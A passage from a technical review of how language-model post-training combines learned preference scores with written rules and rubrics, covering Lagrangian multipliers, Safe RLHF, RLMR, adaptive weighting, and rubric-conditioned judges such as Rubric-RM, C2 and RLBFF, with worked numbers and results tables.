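$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{pref}}]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[v]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

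The price $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. With $\lambda$ fixed, it improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r_{\text{pref}}-\lambda v$. It then measures the violation rate $\hat v$ in the latest answers and changes the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat v-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it.

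In the blue-sky example, A and D break the word limit, so the violation rate is 50%. With a target limit of 10% on that rate, a step size of 5 and a starting penalty of 0, the first update raises the penalty to $5\times(0.5-0.1)=2$. A's reward falls from 4 to 2 and D's from 0 to −2, while B and C keep their 3 and 1, so B overtakes A. The advantages are the same as for a sum with a weight of 2, so A's is still +0.53. If half the answers still broke the rule at the next update, the penalty would rise to 4 and A's advantage would fall to zero. A third update at the same violation rate would raise the penalty to 6 and lower A's advantage to −0.29.

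### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

People can discuss a requirement such as "at most one answer in ten may exceed the length limit" without knowing anything about the preference model, but a weight of 4 only has meaning relative to that model's scores. If a new preference model spreads the same answers over twice the range, the weight has to double to have the same effect, and the update will make that change automatically.

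The limit applies to the average violation rate across prompts, and every prompt has the same penalty weight, $\lambda$. The policy gains by breaking the rule wherever doing so raises the preference score by more than $\lambda$, so the remaining violations tend to collect on the prompts where following the rule would lower that score most. That may be fine for a word limit. With a safety rule, those prompts could be the ones where a harmful answer is most useful to the person asking. Setting the limit to zero doesn't easily fix this, because each violation then raises $\lambda$ and nothing lowers it.

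Some limits can't be met. If the grader wrongly fails 12% of compliant answers, even a perfect policy can't meet a 10% limit on measured violations, and the multiplier keeps rising. When the multiplier is very high, the preference score hardly matters, as with the weight of 20 in the earlier example. The multiplier can also rise without teaching the policy anything, because under GRPO a penalty applied to every answer in a group cancels out. One safeguard is to cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its language model experiments. The policy may then miss the limit, but the designer can tell something is wrong if the multiplier stays at the cap.

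The multiplier can also oscillate, because it responds to violations only after they occur. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, describes how the penalty is first too low and then overshoots, so the policy alternates between breaking the rule and being too cautious. With the settings above, one update can raise the multiplier by as much as 4.5 but lower it by no more than 0.5. If the multiplier has reached 6 and the violation rate drops to 5%, it takes eight updates to return to 4. A smaller step reduces the overshoot but leaves the penalty too low for longer at the start. To reduce the oscillation, the paper adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which brings multipliers to GRPO, describes normalizing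 them so that one constraint can dominate the update when necessary without destabilizing it.

### Constrained training of language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a chat model based on Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. A preference model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels gave the cost a meaningful zero, which preference scores lack, so a positive cost means that an answer is probably harmful.

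Their multiplier update works on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\bar C-c_{\max}\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is a running average of the cost and $c_{\max}$ is the limit. With a multiplier of 1 and the first round's step size of 0.01, an average cost two points over the limit raises the multiplier by about 2%. Dividing the policy update by $1+\lambda$ keeps it from growing along with the price.

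Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round brought new comparisons and the later ones added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 is a better test of the multiplier. With GPT-4 as judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier. The team didn't test any weights between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer.

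Safe RLHF limits a learned cost score, so it isn't quite a hybrid of preferences and rules. In the second and third rounds, the average cost had to be −3 or lower, so an answer at −9 could offset one at +3, to which the model assigns about a 95% probability of being harmful. A limit on the rate of pass-or-fail violations allows no such offset, because a very safe answer counts the same as one that barely passes. But pass-or-fail labels may provide a poorer training signal. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, perhaps because such a classifier doesn't learn which of two harmful answers is worse.

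In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training from pushing a score too high. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Neither was a general preference model or a rubric. Raising either score past a certain value made the replies worse according to a set of other automatic measures. The team therefore set targets near those values and trained the policy to reach them while staying close to the starting model. In the best version, a reward's multiplier could turn negative, so training could lower a score that had passed its target.

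Moskovitz and colleagues found that adjusting the weights during training to meet set targets worked better than using fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, but finding the targets also took ten runs. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. They also had to stabilize the multipliers that set the weights, by keeping them within fixed bounds and using little momentum, so that a multiplier would not stay high long after the policy had met its target. They found a way to adjust the targets within a single run by periodically checking the evaluation measure, but this requires a trustworthy measure of quality during training.

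Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), from 2024, comes closer to a hybrid reward. As the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, training maximizes a reward model's score while a "mixture of judges", made up of coded rules and language models, enforces constraints on answers. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), which builds on CGPO, states the optimization problem formally, but the condition as printed requires only that the policy have some chance of satisfying every constraint. Nearly any policy meets that condition, so how strictly the constraints are enforced has to depend on how the optimizer treats violations. CGPO separates answers that pass every judge from those that don't, so it works more like a pass/fail check than a penalty whose weight is learned during training.

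The survey reports that CGPO outperformed standard RLHF methods by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions. CGPO also includes a warm-up stage that trains directly on preference pairs, so the judges may not account for all of the improvement.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) returns to Safe RLHF's learned models and adjusts a multiplier within direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning loop. The multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and then fell, as intended. Training took only 20 steps, though it started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. A looser limit made the answers more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers chose 1.495 as a good compromise. A limit of 1.495 on a learned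 cost is no easier to interpret than a weight, so the method only replaces one number to tune with another. The advantage of choosing a limit is clearest when it applies to something people can recognize, such as the number of answers over 80 words.

Other work focuses on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the usual theory promises convergence only for averages over training, whereas a developer releases the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the last policy under a modified update. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires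 every policy that runs during training to meet the constraints, which matters if real people are giving feedback on the answers. All these guarantees apply to the measured cost, so they do not protect against a cost model or grader that misjudges answers.

### A penalty set separately for each group

A multiplier changes slowly and applies to all prompts, whereas *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a new penalty for every group of answers. The method, developed at Tencent for creative writing, combines a preference model trained on 200,000 labelled comparisons with a grader. The grader turns the prompt's requirements into a checklist and passes an answer only if it meets every item.

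The penalty $\delta$ has to be large enough to push every violating answer below the group's average. For $n$ answers, of which $k$ break a requirement, the condition is

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{n}{n-k}\,\big(r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}+\gamma-\bar r\big),$$

where $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest preference score among the violating answers, $\bar r$ is the group's average score before any penalty, and $\gamma$ is the required distance below the new average. The factor $n/(n-k)$ appears because penalizing the violating answers also lowers the average they have to fall below.

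In the blue-sky group, $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is 4 and the average is 2, so with $\gamma=1$ the penalty is $2\times(4+1-2)=6$. This lowers A's score to −2, D's to −6 and the group average to −1. The advantages are then −0.29 for A, +1.18 for B, +0.59 for C and −1.47 for D. If the preference scores were 8, 6, 2 and 0, the penalty would rise to 10 and A's advantage would still be negative. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight, and an answer that breaks the rule can't have a positive advantage if the grader detects the violation.

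Unlike a gate, this method can let an answer that breaks the limit outscore one that complies. Suppose only A breaks the limit and the other three answers score 3, 3 and 0. The penalty is then 3⅓, which leaves A at ⅔, above the compliant answer that scored 0. When few answers comply, the penalty can instead be too strong. If 15 of 16 answers break a rule, the penalty is 16 times the bracketed term, and the one compliant answer gets an advantage close to +3.9, almost regardless of how well written it is. If all the answers break the rule, the formula divides by zero, so training discards the group. It also discards groups in which every preference score is very high or very low.

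The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude models scored the first two columns. The win rate is measured against answers that human experts picked as the best from six strong models. The last two columns show results on instruction-following tests.

| Training reward | WritingBench | Win rate | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Preference model alone | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
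| Grader alone | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR, groups not filtered | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

(For the preference model alone, the paper's text gives a WritingBench score of 6.35 instead of 7.05.)

RLMR beat both of its components on three of the four measures, while the grader alone was best on ComplexBench. RLMR also beat the equal average on every measure, but the filter accounts for much of its lead in writing. Without the filter, RLMR's gain over the average on WritingBench was 0.21 points instead of 0.80, but it still gained 3.9 and 3.1 points in instruction following. The filter therefore seems to have helped mostly with style, and the penalty with compliance. On three other models, RLMR also beat the average on every measure, except that a DeepSeek model with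 8 billion parameters scored 52.35% on ComplexBench with RLMR and 53.91% with the average.

Liao and colleagues argue that fixed weights can reward well-written answers that violate constraints. The average they tested is less prone to this than a badly scaled sum, because it put both scores between 0 and 1, so no failing answer could outrank a passing one. A well-written failing answer could still get a positive advantage if most of its group also failed, and RLMR prevents this. But the team tested only equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show how RLMR compares with a larger fixed weight on the grader.

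In human comparisons on 200 prompts, raters preferred RLMR's answer to that of the model trained on the equal average in 33.5% of cases, and to the preference-only model's in 45.5%. The rest were ties or losses. Both figures are well below the 72.75% win rate in the paper's abstract. One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about treating any violation as complete failure. A doctor wants a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with an exact opening and closing sentence. The preference-only model omitted the required opening and scored 3 points, while the model trained on the average included both sentences but wrote a formulaic reply and scored 2.

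### Weights that follow progress

The remaining methods change the weights during training. The simplest follow a fixed schedule, such as gradually lowering the weight of the holistic score in the prompt-level reward specifications. Others adjust the weights according to how well the policy scores on each reward.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, set a target $\rho_k$ for each reward and raise the weight of any reward whose average $\bar R_k$ lags behind its target:

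$$\tilde w_k=w_k\big(1+\alpha\,(\rho_k-\bar R_k)\big),\qquad w_k\leftarrow\beta\,w_k+(1-\beta)\,\tilde w_k .$$

The factor $\alpha$ is larger for rewards below target than for those above it, so weights rise faster than they fall. The method clips $\tilde w_k$ to a fixed range before the smoothing step on the right. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, a reward with a weight of 1, a target of 0.9 and an average of 0.5 would get a new weight of 1.04. The update resembles the multiplier's, but the lower bound keeps a reward influencing training after it reaches its target, and the upper bound prevents a reward with an impossible target from dominating training.

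*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses no targets. It weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores in the batch divided by their mean. The idea is that once nearly all answers earn a similar score, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

Both papers compare their methods with fixed weights, under GRPO and under GDPO's per-reward normalization.

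| Test | Normalization | Fixed weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgePanel, RewardBench | GRPO | 87.45% | 89.98% |
| JudgePanel, RewardBench | GDPO | 89.74% | 91.33% |
| JudgePanel, RM-Bench | GRPO | 83.98% | 85.64% |
| JudgePanel, RM-Bench | GDPO | 84.98% | 87.54% |
| SAW, tool calling, 1.5B model | GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% |
| SAW, tool calling, 1.5B model | GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% |
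| SAW, tool calling, 3B model | GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% |
| SAW, tool calling, 3B model | GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| SAW, summaries (out of 20) | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.80 |
| SAW, summaries (out of 20) | GDPO | 18.80 | 19.07 |

Adjusted weights performed better in every comparison, but SAW's gains in tool calling range from only 0.08 to 1.04 points. He and colleagues averaged four evaluation runs, which reduces noise in the testing but not the variation between training runs. For summaries, the same Gemini model supplied both the rewards and the final scores. However, SAW adds less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with 159% to 189% for an alternative that compares the rewards' gradients.

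None of these tasks is general preference training. JudgePanel trains a model to judge other models' answers, with rewards for a correct verdict, useful discussion, efficiency and format. SAW's tool-calling rewards come from automatic checks, and its summary rewards come from a prompted judge. Using either method with a learned preference score would raise the problem of scale again, because a target of 0.9 makes sense for a pass rate, but a score without a fixed range has no obvious target.

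A more serious problem with SAW is that the coefficient of variation depends on where the scale's zero is set. The blue-sky preference scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58, so their coefficient is 0.79. The rule's coefficient is 1, so the preference score gets 44% of the weight. Adding 10 to every preference score changes nothing about the answers, but it reduces that share to 12%. He et al. acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring from the lowest score in the batch, but one terrible answer could then shift the weights for all the others.

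The formula also has the odd effect of weakening a pass-or-fail rule as the policy learns to follow it. For a rule that a fraction $p$ of answers meet, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If the preference score's coefficient stays at 0.79, breaking the rule is equivalent to losing 5.5 preference points when 5% of answers comply, 1.3 when half do, and only 0.3 when 95% do. The last violations therefore carry little penalty. A multiplier also falls as violations become rare, but only after they drop below a rate that the designer has chosen. SAW allows a designer to multiply its weights by fixed priorities, which would raise all three penalties without changing the pattern.

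*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with training on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics, this raised scores by 0.011 to 0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1, at four model sizes. Each step also took about half the time or less. The paper didn't use a preference model. In a hybrid, the same schedule would leave the word limit unenforced while the policy trained on the preference score, and the policy could go back to writing answers like A.

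## Can a single preference model take written criteria as input?

Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards each added two separate scores. A rubric-conditioned preference model instead takes the text of the criteria, $c$, as input and returns one score, $r(x,c,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Some versions compare two answers and output which is better. For the blue-sky prompt, $c$ could be the sentence "The answer has at most 80 words". A model that applied it strictly would rank B, the clear answer within the limit, above A, the vivid answer that exceeds it.

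With such a model, the designer doesn't set a balancing weight. The penalty for breaking the limit depends on the comparisons the model learned from and can vary between prompts, so ten extra words might greatly lower the score of a caption but hardly affect that of a chat reply. The designer can add a sentence about priorities to $c$, but then has to test whether the scores change accordingly.

The effects of edits are also less predictable. In a sum, deleting the word limit lowers B's and C's scores by exactly $w$ points and doesn't change A's or D's. In a conditioned model, the same deletion changes the input to a neural network, so all four scores may change, or none. Even the gap between B and C may change, though both met the limit. A developer can read each rule's contribution to a sum directly, but can measure a rule's effect on a conditioned model only by scoring the answers again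 without it. The result depends on which other criteria remain in the text.

The argument for accepting this loss of transparency is that a prompt rarely settles which answer is better. Human annotators agree with one another on only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets, as Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, and they attribute much of the disagreement to unstated context. Suppose $c$ is the criterion that really matters and $\hat c$ is the one the model receives. Write $\Delta$ for the true lead of one answer over another, and $\hat\Delta$ for the model's estimate of it. Then

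$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\;\le\;|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right measures how badly the model applies the correct criterion, and the second measures the effect of giving it the wrong one. Suppose B's true lead over A is 4 under the word limit. The model might estimate 3 when given the limit and −1 when given "Use vivid language" instead. The total error is then 5, of which 1 comes from misapplying the limit and 4 from using the wrong criterion. If a designer writes the correct criteria by hand, only the first kind of error can occur, whereas a system that generates its own rubrics can make both.

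### How OpenRubrics turns preferences into rubrics

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics automatically from existing preference data and trains a judge, Rubric-RM, to use them. The data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Many of these labels don't come directly from people. For science and medical questions, two existing reward models rank the answers, and the best and worst become the pair. For one set of instruction-following prompts, an answer counts as preferred if it passes every check written in code.

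GPT-4.1 Mini then receives the prompt and both answers, with their labels, and writes a rubric. It lists the prompt's explicit requirements as hard rules. It also looks for specific reasons the preferred answer is better and restates them as general principles, without mentioning facts from either answer. For the blue-sky prompt, with B preferred to C, it might list the 80-word limit as a hard rule and "The response explains the cause, not just the result" as a principle.

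A filter removes rubrics that don't fit the labels. A language model compares the two answers again, this time with the rubric in its prompt, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the model picks the answer labelled as preferred. If a prompt has more than two ranked answers, the model must match at least half of the labelled pairwise orderings when using the rubric, and only the matching pairs stay.

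This filter is a weak test of a rubric, because a model that can already identify the better answer will recover the label even with a useless rubric. It also removes the cases that matter most to a hybrid reward. Suppose raters preferred A to B because A is vivid, but the rubric contains the word limit, which A exceeds. A model that follows the rubric picks B and disagrees with the label, so the filter removes the pair. The remaining data contains few examples in which a rule should override the raters' preference, so the judge gets little direct training on such conflicts.

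The last step trains two copies of Qwen3-8B on the filtered data. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone. The other learns to compare two answers, given the prompt and the rubric, by imitating written judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In their instructions for those judgments, Liu and colleagues first ask for a "Gatekeeper Criterion", which a reader can check objectively, such as a word limit. The trained judge may therefore have learned something like a gate, though its design doesn't enforce one.

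One of their examples resembles the blue-sky case. The task is to write a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose a longer answer that broke the limit, one of them after marking both answers as compliant. Rubric-RM generated a rubric that listed the limit as a hard rule, and its judge chose the single-paragraph answer.

### What Rubric-RM's gains measure

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 8.4% over baselines of similar size. This is the difference in percentage points between the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM, which averaged 70.1% across ten tests, and the best 7-billion-parameter baseline, RM-R1, which averaged 61.7%. Majority voting over five judgments raised Rubric-RM's average to 73.0%.

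Most of Rubric-RM's improvement over RM-R1 came on tests of explicit instructions. It scored 76.1% on FollowBench, compared with RM-R1's 56.3%, and 34.4% on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, compared with 20.6%. It led by only 1.8 points on HelpSteer3, a collection of general preferences, and by 1.5 on the chat portion of RM-Bench. Written criteria seem to help most when the prompt contains requirements that a judge might overlook.

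The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because this version of RM-R1 builds on the older Qwen2.5 and was trained on different data. Without further training, Qwen3-8B scored only 57.7% when prompted to write a rubric and then judge, so the newer base model alone can't explain the result. A better control would be Qwen3-8B trained on the same pairs without rubrics.

Liu and colleagues also used Rubric-RM to train policies. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those labels with DPO. The chat column averages four scores from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two of them adjusted for style or length.

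| Source of preference labels | IFEval | InfoBench | Chat average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Skywork, a general preference model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| RLCF, which uses checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |

Rubric-RM raised scores on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, by 3.5 points more than Skywork did, and chat scores by 0.7 points more. Its advantage in chat depends on adjusting for style. On Arena-Hard, it led Skywork 53.1 to 50.3 with the adjustment and trailed 52.9 to 55.1 without it. Most of the other methods' scores come from an earlier paper. When Liu and colleagues retested the RLCF model on InfoBench, it scored 81.5 instead of 84.1, which would put Rubric-RM ahead. On HealthBench, a version of Rubric-RM trained for science raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8, while RM-R1's labels raised it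 to 22.7.

These policies learned from fixed pairs, and Liu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to later work. An optimizer such as GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so it can't use a pairwise verdict directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give one solution in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The policy first writes a reference answer by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge then compares every other answer with this reference once in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins both comparisons, ½ if it wins one and 0 if it loses both. This puts the reward on a fixed scale but doesn't distinguish narrow wins from overwhelming ones.

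Rubric-ARM also trains the rubric writer and the judge by reinforcement learning, alternating between them. The judge is rewarded for predicting the preference label and for discussing every criterion in the required format. The writer is rewarded when the judge predicts the label correctly using its rubric. The reported average gain on preference benchmarks is 4.7%. But neither reward measures whether the judge applies the criteria faithfully. A judge that discusses a word limit correctly and then ignores it when choosing an answer still gets full reward if its choice matches the label.

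### When a rubric makes the judgment worse

Generated rubrics can also lead a judge away from the right answer. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. They trained two judges to reason before choosing, one from Tulu3-8B and one from Qwen3-8B, then gave each judge rubrics written by its own base model. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and the comparison used 300 examples that each had both a good and a bad rubric.

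| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A bad rubric reduced accuracy by more than ten points, to below the judges' accuracy without a rubric, so the judges clearly respond to the text. However, GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so "good" here partly means that the rubric favours the right answer.

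C2 trains the judge to recognize bad rubrics and ignore them. For each preference pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara then measure how each one changes the margin,

$$m(r)=\log p(\text{preferred}\mid r)-\log p(\text{rejected}\mid r),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the base model, acting as judge, assigns to each answer being the better one. A rubric is helpful if it leads to the correct choice with a larger margin than the judge had without it, and misleading if it leads to the wrong choice with a lower margin. Suppose the judge alone gives the preferred answer a 60% chance, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still chooses correctly.

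The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair of answers become training data. DPO trains a rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics. GRPO trains the judge, with separate rewards for the correct format, preference and rubric label. In use, the judge labels the rubric before it compares the answers. If it labels the rubric misleading, the system discards the verdict and reruns the judge without a rubric.

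C2 also includes a judge trained on the same preference pairs without rubrics, a control that the Rubric-RM results lack. The figures are averages over four preference benchmarks.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without rubrics | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Same judge, given its base model's rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Same judge, given rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

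C2 beat the judge without rubrics by 3.3 and 3.8 points. It uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but it still led by about two points or more on RewardBench when the other judge used equal computation for majority voting. C2 also trained on nearly three times as many examples, because each preference pair was repeated with a helpful rubric and with a misleading one. Kawabata and Sugawara then used each judge to label pairs for DPO. The Tulu3 policy trained on C2's labels won 25.0% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 19.0% for the policy trained on the other judge's labels. For Qwen3, the figures were 40.9% and 38.2%.

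The misleading examples mattered most. Removing them lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks by 3.6 points for Tulu3 and 2.8 for Qwen3. In a test where nine out of ten rubrics were bad, the ordinary Qwen3 judge fell to 52% accuracy, while C2 reached 70%.

In C2, the rubric writer sees both answers as well as the prompt, so a stronger model can work out which answer is better and write criteria that this answer meets. Some of Tulu3's 15-point gain with the 32-billion-parameter model's rubrics may therefore come from the larger model's judgment of which answer is better. A rubric that a designer wrote in advance couldn't include that judgment.

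C2's definition of "misleading" poses a more serious problem for a hybrid reward because it depends entirely on the preference label. If raters tend to choose long answers, an 80-word limit will often lead the judge away from the label, and training will treat the limit as misleading. The judge then learns to ignore the limit in the cases where the designer added it to correct the raters. Learning to ignore rubrics is useful when a model generates them and many are poor. But a designer who writes a rule deliberately would want the judge to follow it, and would have to remove the option to ignore it.

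### Models that accept principles from the user

Other projects train a model to accept whatever principle the user writes. SALMON, a 2023 method from Sun and colleagues, introduced "instructable" reward models that take instructions in ordinary language. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SALMON team released a policy trained with such a model but not the reward model or its data, and didn't systematically test how it adapted to new principles.

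Yu and colleagues designed RewardAnything to take a written principle as input and judge answers by it. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Ten language models wrote answers for each prompt and principle, and four strong models ranked the answers by how well they followed the principle. Yu and colleagues then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the consensus rankings. On the unseen principles, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for its base model.

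A version trained and used without principles scored 67.4%, so the principles add about 14 points on this test. The model can rank many pairs correctly without them, probably because the answers come from models of very different strength, and a stronger model's answer will often be better under any principle. The score of 81.9% therefore overstates how closely the model follows the written principles.

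Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 safety prompts with RewardAnything as the only reward. They wrote one long principle saying that the policy should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid over-refusal. Their policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than one trained on Skywork's preference score, and its refusals of unsafe prompts were more constructive. The main practical appeal of the approach is that a paragraph of instructions replaces a preference dataset. However, the comparison mostly confirms that stating an aim helps, because the Skywork model was never given the aims in the principle.

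NVIDIA's binary flexible feedback takes its principles from people's written comments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started with reviews in which up to three annotators explained what was good or bad about an answer. A language model extracted principles from each review, such as "clarity", along with a yes or no for whether the answer met them, and had to quote the supporting words. The team kept a principle only if every other annotator had raised a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million candidates to about 33,000 with distinct meanings. The preference model reads a prompt, an answer and one principle, and its reward is

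$$r(x,c,y)=\log P(\text{yes}\mid x,c,y)-\log P(\text{no}\mid x,c,y).$$

A 90% chance that the answer meets the principle gives a reward of about 2.2. The fast version generates a single token and takes under a tenth of a second per comparison. The version that reasons first takes more than ten seconds, which slows reinforcement learning considerably because the policy may write dozens of answers to each prompt.

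This model is closer to a trained grader than to a full hybrid. It judges answers against one principle at a time, and the team removed "helpfulness" from the list of principles because it describes overall quality. General preferences can affect its judgments only indirectly, for instance if it is more likely to rate a well-written answer as clear.

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test whether a model applies the stated principle. It contains 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one answer met a principle and the other didn't. Their fast model chose correctly in 91.6% of cases, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that wasn't given the principle reached 89.5%. The answer that meets a principle is usually also the better answer overall, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes applying the principle from picking the better answer. The gap was wider for clarity (90.6%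 against 84.4%) and for avoiding repetition (100% against 89.7%), while the ordinary model did slightly better on the accuracy principle.

The choice of principle affected the results. On JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, the fast model scored 76.3% with a principle suited to each category and 70.9% when it always received "accuracy of information". The ordinary model scored 68.9%, so much of the fast model's advantage depended on someone choosing the right principle for each kind of question.

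The team also trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, using the slower version as the reward. Each prompt came with one principle, which the policy couldn't see. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for training with the Bradley–Terry model. Since the slower version also reasons before it scores, this result doesn't separate the benefit of principles from the benefit of reasoning.

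### Does the model follow the text or its own taste?

A model that ranks B above A when given the 80-word limit might have done so without the limit. A stronger test keeps the same answers and reverses the criterion. Given "The answer has at least 120 words", the model should rank A first. If it still ranks B first, it is relying on its learned preferences.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset on this plan, with over 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each pair of answers appears twice, with criteria that lead to opposite preferences, so a model that ignores the criterion gets exactly half the examples right. Existing models benefited from seeing the criterion but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. After training on such reversals, a 7-billion-parameter reward model applied the criteria better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did. This is the most direct evidence that a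 trained preference model can follow a written criterion. It also suggests that training data should include cases in which the criterion changes which answer is preferred. OpenRubrics' filter tends to remove such cases. But the team designed the examples to be easy to judge once the criterion is known, and each example has just one criterion.

Models find long instructions harder to apply. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models, two of them trained reward models, a profile of an imaginary user and asked which of two answers that user would prefer. The best models were over 99% accurate when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, but none reached 75% with the full profile of about 200 statements of values and four of style. The 99% figure is high partly because the benchmark includes only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given just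 the relevant preferences. The drop is still informative, because a model given a long rubric has a similar problem of finding the criterion that matters. When the user's values and style preferences favoured different answers, the models tended to follow style. Without any profile, the reward models favoured wordy, confident answers, and a written word limit would have to overcome that preference for wordiness.

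A judge trained on rubrics may also pay little attention to individual criteria. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly deleted a few criteria from each rubric in a training set and retrained the judge. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. They conclude that many generated criteria are redundant, but an inattentive judge would produce the same result, and the two explanations can't be distinguished by accuracy on preference labels.

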